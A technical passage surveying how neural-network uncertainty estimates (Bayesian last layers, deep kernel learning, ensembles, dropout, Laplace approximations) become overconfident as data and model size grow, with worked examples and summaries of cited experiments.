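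Choosing $\eta$ by the usual Bayesian criterion fails because that criterion also favors the misleading mixture. SafeBayes tries a range of values and, for each one, predicts every outcome from the earlier ones. It scores the predictions of individual posterior draws and averages the scores, whereas ordinary Bayes averages the predictions and then scores the result. A posterior spread over many bad models does poorly on this test. In the experiment with constant noise, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. With the noiseless points, it needed about twice as many observations as in the constant-noise case to reach the same accuracy, which is as good as could be expected when half of the observations carry almost no information.

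Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behaves this way. Adding a little noise to the noiseless points makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

A fixed $\eta$ also doesn't stop the stated deviation from shrinking as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it can't fix the overconfidence of a model with a missing feature. For the straight line at $x = 1$ with 10,000 observations, setting $\eta = 0.4$ widens the stated deviation, so that the error is about 13 stated deviations instead of 20. To make the stated deviation equal to the error of 0.2, the analyst would need $\eta = 0.0025$, which treats the 10,000 observations as 25. At a million observations, $\eta$ would have to be a hundred times smaller than that.

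## What is lost when the features are learned from the same data

A Bayesian last layer computes its error bars as if the learned features were fixed. But another training run on the same data would have produced different features, and the error bars don't include that uncertainty.

### The missing term

Write $\theta$ for all the weights below the last layer. Each $\theta$ gives its own features, and a Bayesian regression on those features gives a prediction $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $s_\theta(x)^2$. If the data leave several values of $\theta$ plausible, the law of total variance gives the full epistemic variance at $x$:

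$$\text{epistemic variance} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[s_\theta(x)^2\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl[\mu_\theta(x)\bigr].$$

The first term is the average of the regressions' predicted variances, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) applies the same law one level up to separate epistemic from aleatoric variance.

The Bayesian last layer defined in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) keeps the hidden weights at single fixed values. With only one $\theta$, predictions cannot vary across values of $\theta$, so the second term is zero.

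Suppose two sets of features fit a website's data equally well. For some visitor and article, the predicted click rate is 0.03 with one set and 0.05 with the other, and a regression on either set gives a standard deviation of 0.002. Each prediction is 0.01 from their mean, so the full standard deviation, with both sets weighted equally, is $\sqrt{0.002^2 + 0.01^2}$, or about 0.010. A Bayesian last layer uses only one of the sets, so its standard deviation is 0.002, about a fifth of the full value.

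The effective dimension gives a rough idea of how the missing term changes with data. Near its trained weights, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to every weight. The trace argument then applies to the whole network. If the data determine $d_{\text{all}}$ directions in the whole network but only $d_{\text{last}}$ in its last layer, the average variances are $\sigma^2 d_{\text{all}}/N$ and $\sigma^2 d_{\text{last}}/N$, and the last layer's error bars are too narrow by a factor of

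$$\sqrt{d_{\text{all}}/d_{\text{last}}}.$$

With $d_{\text{last}} = 100$ and $d_{\text{all}} = 2{,}500$, the factor is 5. More data doesn't change it once both counts have levelled off. But $d_{\text{last}}$ can't exceed the number of features, while $d_{\text{all}}$ may keep rising as data reveals finer detail. If $d_{\text{all}}$ reached 10,000 with $d_{\text{last}}$ still at 100, the factor would be 10. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that adding an approximation of the earlier layers' derivatives never gives a smaller variance than the plain last layer, though both variances shrink to zero as data grows.

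That calculation concerns inputs like those in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs can fare much worse.

### New inputs that land among old ones

In the previous section, a new input got a wide error bar because one of its features had been zero throughout the training data. Nothing in training pushes a network to learn such a feature, because training favors features that help predict the outcomes in the training set. A property that did not help predict those outcomes can disappear from the last layer.

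The formula for $s(x)$ sees only features, so two inputs with the same features get the same error bar. If $k$ training inputs share the features $\phi$, the variance at $\phi$ is at most what those $k$ observations would give by themselves:

$$s^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Suppose every article in a website's training data is short, and the network has learned features that record the topic but not the length. A 10,000-word sports article then gets the same features as 40,000 observations of short sports articles. If the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the network's estimated standard deviation for the long article's click rate is at most $0.3/200 = 0.0015$. If long articles have a click rate 0.02 lower, the prediction is off by at least 13 estimated standard deviations. Four times as much data on short articles would halve the estimated standard deviation without reducing the error,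 making the network more overconfident.

This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from an unrelated part of the plane ended up on top of one of the clusters.

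They also trained models that put an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's features. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and checked whether the models were less certain about photographs of house numbers. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. One model scored 0.498 with an ordinary network and 0.959 with a network that approximately preserved distances between inputs. Its accuracy on familiar images was 93.6% with the ordinary network and 95.7% with the other, so it was hard to tell from accuracy that the ordinary network's uncertainty was no better than guessing.

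The comparison is confounded because the two networks also had different architectures. A second model of the same type scored 0.876 even without the constraint, and a standard classifier with no Gaussian process scored 0.932.

The constraint requires distances in feature space to stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert .$$

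The lower bound stops different inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. Van Amersfoort and colleagues enforce this constraint only approximately, and their network's downsampling steps break it.

Classifiers are especially prone to discarding information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reviews work on "neural collapse", in which long training pulls all the examples of a class towards a single point in feature space. With 10 classes, the 10 points span only nine dimensions, however many features the network has. A Bayesian last layer could still give a wide error bar to a new input with a component outside those nine dimensions, but it can be overconfident about new inputs that the network maps into them.

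Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on distance in feature space scored an AUROC of 0.537. In another experiment, they trained an approximate Bayesian last layer on fixed image features to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and the model got worse at recognising unfamiliar classes, approaching a model that represents no uncertainty about its weights.

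More varied data helps because the network then has to keep more distinctions. To measure how much information the features retained, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would never have the unfamiliar ones for training. Accuracy improved with larger networks and more data, but only slowly. Even for the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, an error of over 5% remained that no method using its features could remove.

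### Noise estimated from outcomes the network has already fitted

Every error bar scales with the noise estimate, which usually comes from the residuals on the training data. A flexible network fits some of the noise as well as the signal, which makes those residuals smaller than the noise. For a correct least-squares model with $p$ freely fitted weights, the average squared residual is expected to be

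$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{N}\right).$$

Here is what that does with $p = 900$:

| Observations | Share of the noise variance left in the residuals | Factor by which the error bars are too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 99.1% | 1.005 |

The textbook correction divides the sum of squared residuals by $N - p$ instead of $N$. But someone using a Bayesian last layer may subtract only the number of features in the last layer, even though the lower layers have also fitted noise. If 100 of the 900 weights are in the last layer, subtracting 100 from the 1,000 observations in the first row leaves the error bars three times too narrow.

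At the extreme, a network passes through every training point. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) works through this case for networks that output their own noise variance. Up to a constant factor, the loss on each training point is

$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the residual. When $r$ reaches zero, only the logarithm is left, and training can lower it without limit by shrinking $\sigma^2$. The paper's remedy is to estimate the noise on data that the network hasn't fitted. An earlier paper, *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019), found the same underestimate in a network whose predictions matched the truth almost perfectly. The estimated variance also failed to grow outside the data, where the predictions were poor.

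More data eases this problem. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks for Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic* (2025) relies on the fact that if the predictions converge to the true averages as $N$ grows, the squared residuals converge on average to the true noise variance. This cause alone therefore produces overconfidence that is worst at the start and fades as data accumulates, unless engineers enlarge the network enough to keep $p/N$ constant.

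The noise estimate can also be too high. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) treats the predictions as fixed and shows that the estimated noise variance then equals the true variance plus the average squared error of the predictions. This happens on held-out data, and it is also why the straight line fitted to a curve gave a noise estimate of 0.508 instead of 0.5.

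### Features chosen with hindsight

*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual two-step procedure. An analyst trains the network to obtain $\theta$, then computes the posterior over the last-layer weights given $\theta$ and the data. The second step uses the same outcomes as the first, but treats the features as if they had been fixed before any outcomes were observed.

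This happens again each time the network is retrained. All the past inputs pass through the new network, and the regression counts all $N$ observations at full weight as evidence about features that those observations helped to determine.

As an extreme case, suppose the outcomes are pure noise and training consists of picking, from 1,000 unrelated candidate features, the one that correlates best with them. The correct weight for every feature is zero. The estimated weight would usually be within two stated standard deviations of zero for a feature fixed in advance, but it is typically about 3.4 away for the best of 1,000. The number of deviations is the same with a million observations as with 10,000, because the estimate and its stated standard deviation both shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

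If the pool of candidates is fixed and all of them are useless, more data doesn't change the ratio of error to stated uncertainty. If some candidates carry real information, more data makes them more likely to be selected, and the ratio falls. A bigger network has a larger pool to select from, which raises the ratio, but only slowly. With a million candidates, the error is typically about 5 standard deviations instead of 3.4.

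Real networks are harder to assess. An analyst could avoid using the same data twice by training the features on one half and fitting the regression on the other, but each step would then have only half the data.

Feature collapse can also occur when a website retrains its network. If the new network gives a rarely shown article nearly the same features as popular ones, its estimated uncertainty about that article drops, even though nobody was shown the article in the meantime.

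### Tests on data with a gap

Error bars should widen in gaps within the training data as well as outside the data's range. Thakur and colleagues examined whether the three usual training objectives produce features that allow this. Maximum likelihood fits the outcomes as closely as possible. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, the most common choice, adds a penalty on large weights. The third objective, the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the outcomes averaged over the prior on the last-layer weights.

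In one experiment, last-layer weights were drawn at random from the prior and the resulting functions were plotted. If all the functions behave alike across a gap in the training data, the posterior can't represent uncertainty there either. With a strong penalty on the weights, the functions hardly varied in the gap, because features that vary there require larger weights and don't improve the fit. Without a penalty, the amount of variation depended on the random restart, and most restarts produced too little. Marginal-likelihood training with a penalty also produced too little variation.

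Thakur and colleagues also state a proposition that, without a penalty, training can keep raising the marginal likelihood by scaling up the features. This can't be right for the marginal likelihood as they define it, because larger features spread the prior's predictions over a wider range of outcomes, which eventually lowers the probability of the outcomes that occurred. Later work on deep kernel learning gives a better argument against using the marginal likelihood as the training objective.

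Their own method, LUNA, trains several linear output heads $f_1, \dots, f_M$ on the same features. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} - \lambda \sum_{i<j} \cos^2\bigl(\nabla_x f_i,\, \nabla_x f_j\bigr).$$

The first term rewards heads that fit the data and penalises large weights. The second compares the heads' gradients, or how each head responds to small changes in the input, and penalises pairs whose gradients point along the same line. The heads therefore have to agree on the data but extrapolate differently, and the shared features must be varied enough to allow this. Thakur and colleagues then discard the heads and fit an ordinary Bayesian linear regression. The method creates feature directions that the data don't cover, and those directions keep their prior variance however large $N$ becomes.

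They tested LUNA on small public regression data sets, after removing the training points where one input variable fell within a chosen range. The table compares predictions inside this gap with predictions outside it, for both LUNA and a conventional Bayesian last layer. The error changes are calculated from their published average errors.

| Data set and variable with the gap | Conventional: change in error | Conventional: change in stated uncertainty | LUNA: change in error | LUNA: change in stated uncertainty |
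|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, superplasticiser | +84% | +5% | +106% | +416% |
| Concrete, cement | +32% | −6% | +29% | +56% |
| Yacht, Froude number | +11% | +24% | −51% | +59% |
| Boston, LSTAT | +7% | −6% | +10% | +29% |
| Boston, RM | +6% | −7% | −5% | −11% |
| Boston, PTRATIO | −1% | −4% | −7% | +61% |

The conventional method fails most clearly in the first row, where its errors nearly doubled in the gap while its stated uncertainty barely changed. But on four of the six data sets its errors were hardly larger inside the gap, so a wider error bar there wouldn't have matched the errors any better. LUNA's increases in uncertainty varied widely between runs (the 416% has a standard deviation of 198 points). An ordinary ensemble of networks did about as well as LUNA, with clearly higher uncertainty in the gap on the same five data sets.

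These results seem to conflict with *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019), which found that Bayesian last layers generally performed well and were less prone to failure in gaps in the data than two popular approximations for whole networks. The results depended heavily on how the features were trained. MAP training failed badly in the gaps of some data sets. Ober and Rasmussen proposed penalised marginal likelihood because MAP gives a network no incentive to learn features useful for uncertainty, but it performed worst of all. The best version also put a prior on the noise variance, which matters because marginal-likelihood training with many adjustable weights tends to push the noise estimate towards zero. All the versions needed careful tuning, and without it every two-layer version did significantly worse on at least one data set.

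The two papers also measured different things. Ober and Rasmussen scored their models by test log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model gave to the actual outcomes. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, objects that a good score in a gap in the training data doesn't show that the model was more uncertain there. A model with narrow error bars scores well if its predictions in the gap happen to be close to the actual outcomes. Thakur and colleagues show two models with almost the same log-likelihood, only one of which was more uncertain in the gap.

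The objection applies only to the good scores. A very bad log-likelihood in a gap still shows that the errors were much larger than the model's predicted uncertainty, so the failures Ober and Rasmussen reported remain evidence of overconfidence.

### When the marginal likelihood rewards collapse

Deep kernel learning replaces the final linear regression with a Gaussian process on the network's features, and usually trains the network by maximizing the marginal likelihood. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) shows why this objective may not guard against overfitting, although many researchers expected it to because it penalizes complexity.

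Let $aM$ be the covariance matrix of the $N$ outcomes, including noise, where $a$ is an overall scale that training can adjust. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

$$-\frac{N}{2}\log a \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\log |M| \;-\; \frac{1}{2a}\,\mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

The last term measures how well the model fits the data. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = \mathbf{y}^\top M^{-1}\mathbf{y}/N$, and substituting it back makes the last term $-N/2$, whatever features the network has learned. At this optimal scale, any further gain must come from the other two terms, which make up the complexity penalty.

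One way to gain is to make $|M|$ small by correlating the data points. For two points with unit variance, no noise and correlation $\rho$, the determinant is $1 - \rho^2$, which is 1 when the points are uncorrelated and about 0.02 when $\rho = 0.99$. A network can correlate two inputs by giving them nearly the same features. If their outcomes differ, the scale $a$ has to rise, which limits the gain. But a large network is flexible enough to correlate most points without fitting the data much worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues derive feature collapse from the same term.

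In a one-dimensional example with 200 points, Ober and colleagues found that deep kernel learning produced a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and gave correlations close to 1 between all inputs. A plain network of the same design, trained on squared error, overfitted less. On several public regression data sets, when they trained on all the data at once, deep kernel learning generally had the best marginal likelihoods and, in most cases, also overfitted more than a plain network.

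Deep kernel learning has worked well elsewhere because engineers usually train on small random batches, and the randomness limits overfitting. In a task of predicting people's ages from photographs, increasing the batch from 100 to 200 images improved the training objective but lowered the average test log-likelihood from −4.7 to −10.4. Plain networks still did worse, scoring about −50, because they could not express epistemic uncertainty. Deep kernel learning is therefore worse than ordinary training only in some settings and on some measures.

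Treating the network's own weights as uncertain mostly fixed the problem. Ober and colleagues used a sampling method that adds noise to each training step, so that the weights move among plausible values instead of settling on one. This approximates the term that a Bayesian last layer leaves out. On the age task, the test log-likelihood rose to 0.42. A plain network sampled the same way reached 0.39, so the Gaussian process on top added little once the features were uncertain too. But sampling also more than halved the prediction error, so not all of the improvement came from better error bars.

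These experiments varied the objective and the batch size more than the amount of data. They show that the incentive to collapse features exists, but not how it changes as data accumulates.

### Is the last layer enough?

Many researchers believe that a Bayesian last layer gives up some quality in exchange for speed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists its neglect of uncertainty in the features as an inherent limitation, and *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) states that such methods can't properly forecast uncertainty where data is sparse. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on a large scale in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* and concluded that the last layer is enough.

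One study compared two linear approximations of the same trained network, one using the derivatives with respect to every weight as features and the other using only those for the last layer. Its theoretical analysis compares marginal likelihoods for networks with random, untrained weights, as the layer widths and the number of observations grow in proportion. In this analysis, the last-layer approximation does worse in one case, when observations far outnumber the width. That case is common. For example, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 last-layer features, and its usual training set has 1.28 million images, about 625 per feature.

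Wilson and colleagues then trained small networks and found that the last layer had the better marginal likelihood by the end of training. They suggest that its earlier disadvantage was an artefact of random weights.

The calculation is weaker support than it looks. Both models are centred on the trained network's predictions, so the residuals on the training data are close to zero and the data-fit term vanishes. This leaves the log-determinant. With the same prior scale, it can't be larger for the last layer than for the whole network, because the whole network's covariance equals the last layer's plus a non-negative contribution from the earlier layers. The comparison therefore favours the model with less variance, when the dispute is about whether that model has too little.

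The experiments are better evidence. On nine regression data sets, the last-layer version matched the whole-network version, with a slightly better log-likelihood on seven. On four image-classification tasks, neither version was consistently better at assigning higher uncertainty to its mistakes and to unfamiliar images. On film reviews classified by GPT-2, an early language model, the AUROC for spotting mistakes was 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for the whole network, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours, compared with 2.55 for the whole network, and used less than a third of the memory.

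For classification, most of these scores depend only on how a model ranks inputs by uncertainty. Dividing every standard deviation by ten would leave an AUROC unchanged, so the last layer can do as well as the whole network on this measure even if its error bars are far too narrow. This may reconcile the result with that of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, who report better calibration when they include the earlier layers.

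The sampling method also sets the noise to zero. The formula for posterior variance then gives zero variance along any direction in which the training data have a component, and the full prior variance along directions in which they have none. In practice, Wilson and colleagues stop the optimiser early, which preserves some variance in directions that the data barely cover. The classification tests show that a last layer can pick out unfamiliar inputs about as well as the linearised whole network, but they therefore leave out the part of the variance that comes from noise and falls as $F/N$.

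Wilson and colleagues suggest that a network's epistemic uncertainty lies in how it uses its features, not in the features themselves. But both of their approximations start from a single trained network, so neither shows how the features might have differed after another training run. Deep ensembles do show this, because each member learns its own features. They were also the strongest method on the image tasks where Wilson and colleagues found it practical to run them.

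## How ensembles, dropout and approximate posteriors behave as data and models grow

A deep ensemble includes the term that a Bayesian last layer omits. Its stated epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between its networks' predictions. Several methods that need less compute also measure disagreement, but they get their varied predictions from a single trained network. No general formula like $\sigma^2F/N$ gives the size of this disagreement, so researchers have measured it by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data.

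### Where the disagreement comes from

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time, so 30 passes over the same image give 30 slightly different answers. A Laplace approximation draws weights from a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, which is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, which include the noisy training steps used by Ober and colleagues, move among many weight settings that fit the data.

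For classifiers, all these methods usually compute epistemic uncertainty from entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when every class is equally likely. Given $M$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input,

$$\text{epistemic} = H\Bigl[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\Bigr] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H[p_j].$$

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the separate predictions, which researchers usually report as aleatoric. Here is the calculation for two networks that must decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog:

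| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total entropy | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

If the photograph shows a dog, both networks in the last row are badly wrong, but the epistemic uncertainty is still zero because it measures only how much the networks disagree, which can't reveal an error they all share.

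When the predictions differ only slightly, epistemic entropy is proportional to the variance of the predicted probabilities, so if it falls as $1/N$, their standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

### More data for the same network

Rosso and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers (ResNets and WideResNets) on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They also trained vision transformers, including some on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels across. For each subset, they averaged the uncertainty over a fixed test set, then fitted a power law to these averages.

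Uncertainty generally fell as a power of $N$, and the exponent depended on the method. Rosso and colleagues reported in a 2025 poster that epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-100 fell fastest with deep ensembles. With dropout, it fell more slowly than the part labelled aleatoric. True aleatoric uncertainty shouldn't fall at all, so the average entropy used to measure it must also include uncertainty from limited training.

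Four subsets spanning a fourfold range are weak evidence for a power law, since many smooth curves look straight on a log-log plot over so short a range. Rosso and colleagues got better evidence from a toy problem, using MCMC on a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They used 12 training sets of 100 to a million points, and the line fitted to the smaller sets also predicted the epistemic uncertainty at the larger ones.

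Uncertainty from a linearised Laplace approximation shrank at close to the classical $1/N$ rate across a thousandfold range of prior strengths. The approximation uses the Bayesian regression formula with the network's derivatives as features, so the rate comes from the number of observations and holds whether or not the predictions are accurate.

The linearised calculation also shows that uncertainty about the weights has less effect on the probabilities when a classifier is confident. A two-class classifier turns a raw score into a probability $\pi$, and a small change in the score changes the probability by $\pi(1-\pi)$ times as much. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 at $\pi = 0.5$ but only 0.002 at $\pi = 0.99$. If more training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, stated epistemic uncertainty therefore falls even where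 the uncertainty in the raw scores stays the same.

The training procedure can even reverse the trend. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. When Rosso and colleagues trained ResNets with both this method and dropout, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data. They tentatively suggest that more data makes the loss surface more curved, which forces the optimiser into broad, flat regions that contain more varied functions. Changing the learning-rate schedule also gave vision transformers completely different uncertainty curves. The direction of a change in disagreement therefore doesn't show how much of that change came from the data.

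The uncertainty curves for fine-tuned language models were almost flat, with an exponent of about zero. Rosso and colleagues started from Phi-2, a pretrained language model, and fine-tuned it on pairs of questions and on school science questions using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. They put a Laplace approximation on the added weights. They think the enormous pretraining set had already determined how uncertain the model would be.

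The shared pretraining may also keep the uncertainty too low, as experiments by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, suggest. They trained small language models that read text one byte at a time, copied a partly trained model, and let the copies see the remaining data in different orders. If the copies share a fraction $f$ of the training, the share of the disagreement they lose, compared with fully separate runs, is about

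$$0.857\, f^{\,0.445}.$$

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and by extrapolation, copies that separate with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82%. LoRA ensembles had only a quarter to half as much disagreement as full copies made at the same point. A method that explores only the LoRA weights of one pretrained model can't show how a model from a different pretraining run would have answered.

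Rosso and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty typically isn't negligible even with a lot of data, in reply to people who think large data sets make Bayesian methods pointless. Their reply is reasonable, but an uncertainty estimate can be far from negligible and still be much smaller than the error.

### Predictable, and possibly too small

The theory that Rosso and colleagues give for linear regression connects uncertainty with error, but only when the model is correct. Let $h = s^2/\sigma^2$ be the epistemic variance divided by the noise variance. The stated epistemic entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(1+h)$. The actual error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, has the same average value if the features are right and the prior is very wide. If the predictions have a lasting gap $b$ from the truth, the average error becomes

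$$\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+h) + \frac{b^2}{2\sigma^2(1+h)} .$$

As data accumulates, $h$ and the stated uncertainty go to zero, but the error approaches $b^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For the straight line fitted to a curve, at $x = 1$ and with 10,000 observations, the stated entropy is 0.0002 and the error is 0.08, about 400 times larger. The stated entropy follows its $1/N$ law throughout, so extrapolating to a million observations would predict its value accurately, even though it already understates the error at 10,000.

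A network's actual error can also follow a power law. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured this error for image classifiers by comparing their predictions with an oracle that supplied the exact class probabilities. The error kept falling as a power of the number of training images even after the total loss had levelled off, because the loss also includes randomness that more data cannot remove. For one architecture, MobileNet, loss and error both spiked between roughly 2,000 and 10,000 images before falling again. Stated uncertainty and error can therefore both appear as straight lines on a log-log graph, and comparing the slopes shows whether they fall at the same rate.

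*Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the average test loss and the variance of that loss both follow power laws in the size of the training set, with related exponents. This is encouraging for ensembles, but the variance of the loss doesn't measure how much the networks' predictions disagree, because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same loss.

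Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate these cases with an exact accounting identity. It is easiest to see for squared error. Suppose an article's true click rate is 0.10 and three networks predict 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17. Their average squared error is 0.00277. Of this, 0.00027 is the variance of the three predictions around their mean of 0.15, and the remaining 0.0025 is the squared error of the mean itself. The ensemble's standard deviation is about 0.016, while its averaged prediction is off by 0.05. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the part that shows up as disagreement "visible" and the rest "invisible", and they prove the equivalent for the loss that language models use:

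$$\text{average member's reducible loss} = \text{disagreement} + \text{ensemble's reducible loss}.$$

On their reading, the power laws that Rosso and colleagues found describe only the visible part.

In their small byte-level models, they also found that disagreement changed at first as training data grew, but stayed nearly constant beyond about 25 bytes of text per parameter. Loss normally keeps falling past that point. If it did here, error fell faster than estimated uncertainty and the models became less overconfident, the opposite of what happens to the straight line. This evidence comes from one family of small models because the public models they studied lacked suitable checkpoints from partway through training.

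### The epistemic uncertainty hole

The comparisons so far kept the network fixed and changed the data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied both. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and to rise with more parameters, since a larger network can fit the same examples in more ways. They also expected it to be higher for unfamiliar inputs.

The first experiment used ten ResNets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 images, uncertainty fell as the training set grew. Below that, uncertainty rose as the set grew, and the ensembles were about as uncertain when right as when wrong.

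Next they trained plain networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, across a grid of layer widths and training-set sizes. They used both ensembles of ten networks and dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST, more data lowered epistemic uncertainty, as they had expected, but so did a larger network. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was highest along a diagonal of the grid, where the network and training set were both small, both medium or both large. It was low for large networks trained on little data, where theory led them to expect a peak. They named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole.

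Short training may explain part of the agreement between networks trained on few images. Every CIFAR-10 network was trained for 200 passes through its data. If the batch size was also fixed, a network with 500 images took a hundredth as many training steps as one with 50,000. Barely trained networks often give every class a similar probability, so their predictions agree. But this doesn't explain why larger networks agreed more than smaller ones on the same images.

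Fellaji and Pennerath then compared the networks' uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar images and measured how well it separated the two. For the digit networks, average uncertainty was always higher on photographs of clothing than on digits, although in ensembles the difference shrank as the networks grew. For the CIFAR-10 networks in two opposite corners of the grid, average uncertainty was lower on photographs of house numbers than on familiar photographs, and the AUROC for detecting the house numbers fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

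One of those corners is the hole. The other contains small networks with a lot of data, which matters most for a system that keeps the same network while its log of observations grows. Fellaji and Pennerath ruled out an artefact but had no explanation for why these networks were less uncertain about house numbers than about ordinary test images. The pattern looks somewhat like variance starvation, which could make the uncertainty about house numbers low, but something else must make it lower than for the test images. Large networks with a lot of data detected the house numbers well.

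### Averages that hide disagreement

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed a reason why larger networks disagree less. Suppose someone divides many trained networks into groups of $m$, averages the predictions in each group, and then measures the disagreement between the groups. If the separate networks' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of 16 networks have one of 0.05, and the averages of 64 have one of 0.025. As $m$ grows, all the groups approach the same average and the disagreement goes to zero. The total obeys

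$$\text{disagreement among all networks} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups},$$

so the uncertainty is still there, but it has moved into the last term, which a comparison of the groups' averages leaves out.

Kirsch demonstrated this with small networks trained on four noisy points from a sine curve. With ten groups of 1 to 64 networks, epistemic uncertainty was lower when the groups were larger, even far from the four points. In another test, regrouping 24 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from 24 groups of one into two groups of 12 lowered the epistemic uncertainty on images of house numbers and made that uncertainty slightly less effective for detecting them. The networks and data were unchanged, so averaging alone caused the drop in uncertainty.

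Kirsch's hypothesis is that a wide network does something similar internally, because its layers add up the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. To see whether disagreement falls with width, Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten:

| Width relative to the smallest network | Accuracy on digits | Epistemic uncertainty, digits | Epistemic uncertainty, clothing | AUROC for detecting clothing |
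|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The widest network's error rate on digits was a quarter lower than the narrowest network's (1.5% versus 2.0%), while its epistemic uncertainty was about three quarters lower. The training data was the same for every width, so this is purely an effect of size. Detection improved slightly because uncertainty fell proportionally less for clothing than for digits. A system that only ranks inputs by uncertainty would have lost nothing, but one that uses the UCB rule would have explored less. The table doesn't show which width had the right amount of uncertainty, since the narrow networks may have had too much.

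Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, under which training from any starting weights is supposed to lead to the same function. That is too strong. In the standard version of the theory, training to zero squared error on inputs $X$ with outcomes $\mathbf{y}$ gives

$$f(x) = \kappa(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y} + \bigl[f_0(x) - \kappa(x)^\top K^{-1} f_0(X)\bigr],$$

where $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training, $K$ is a fixed matrix of similarities between training inputs, and $\kappa(x)$ holds the similarities between them and $x$. The part in square brackets is zero at the training inputs but generally differs between networks elsewhere. It disappears everywhere only if the networks start with zero output. Infinite width alone therefore doesn't force an ensemble to agree about unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch does call the connection to this theory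 speculative.

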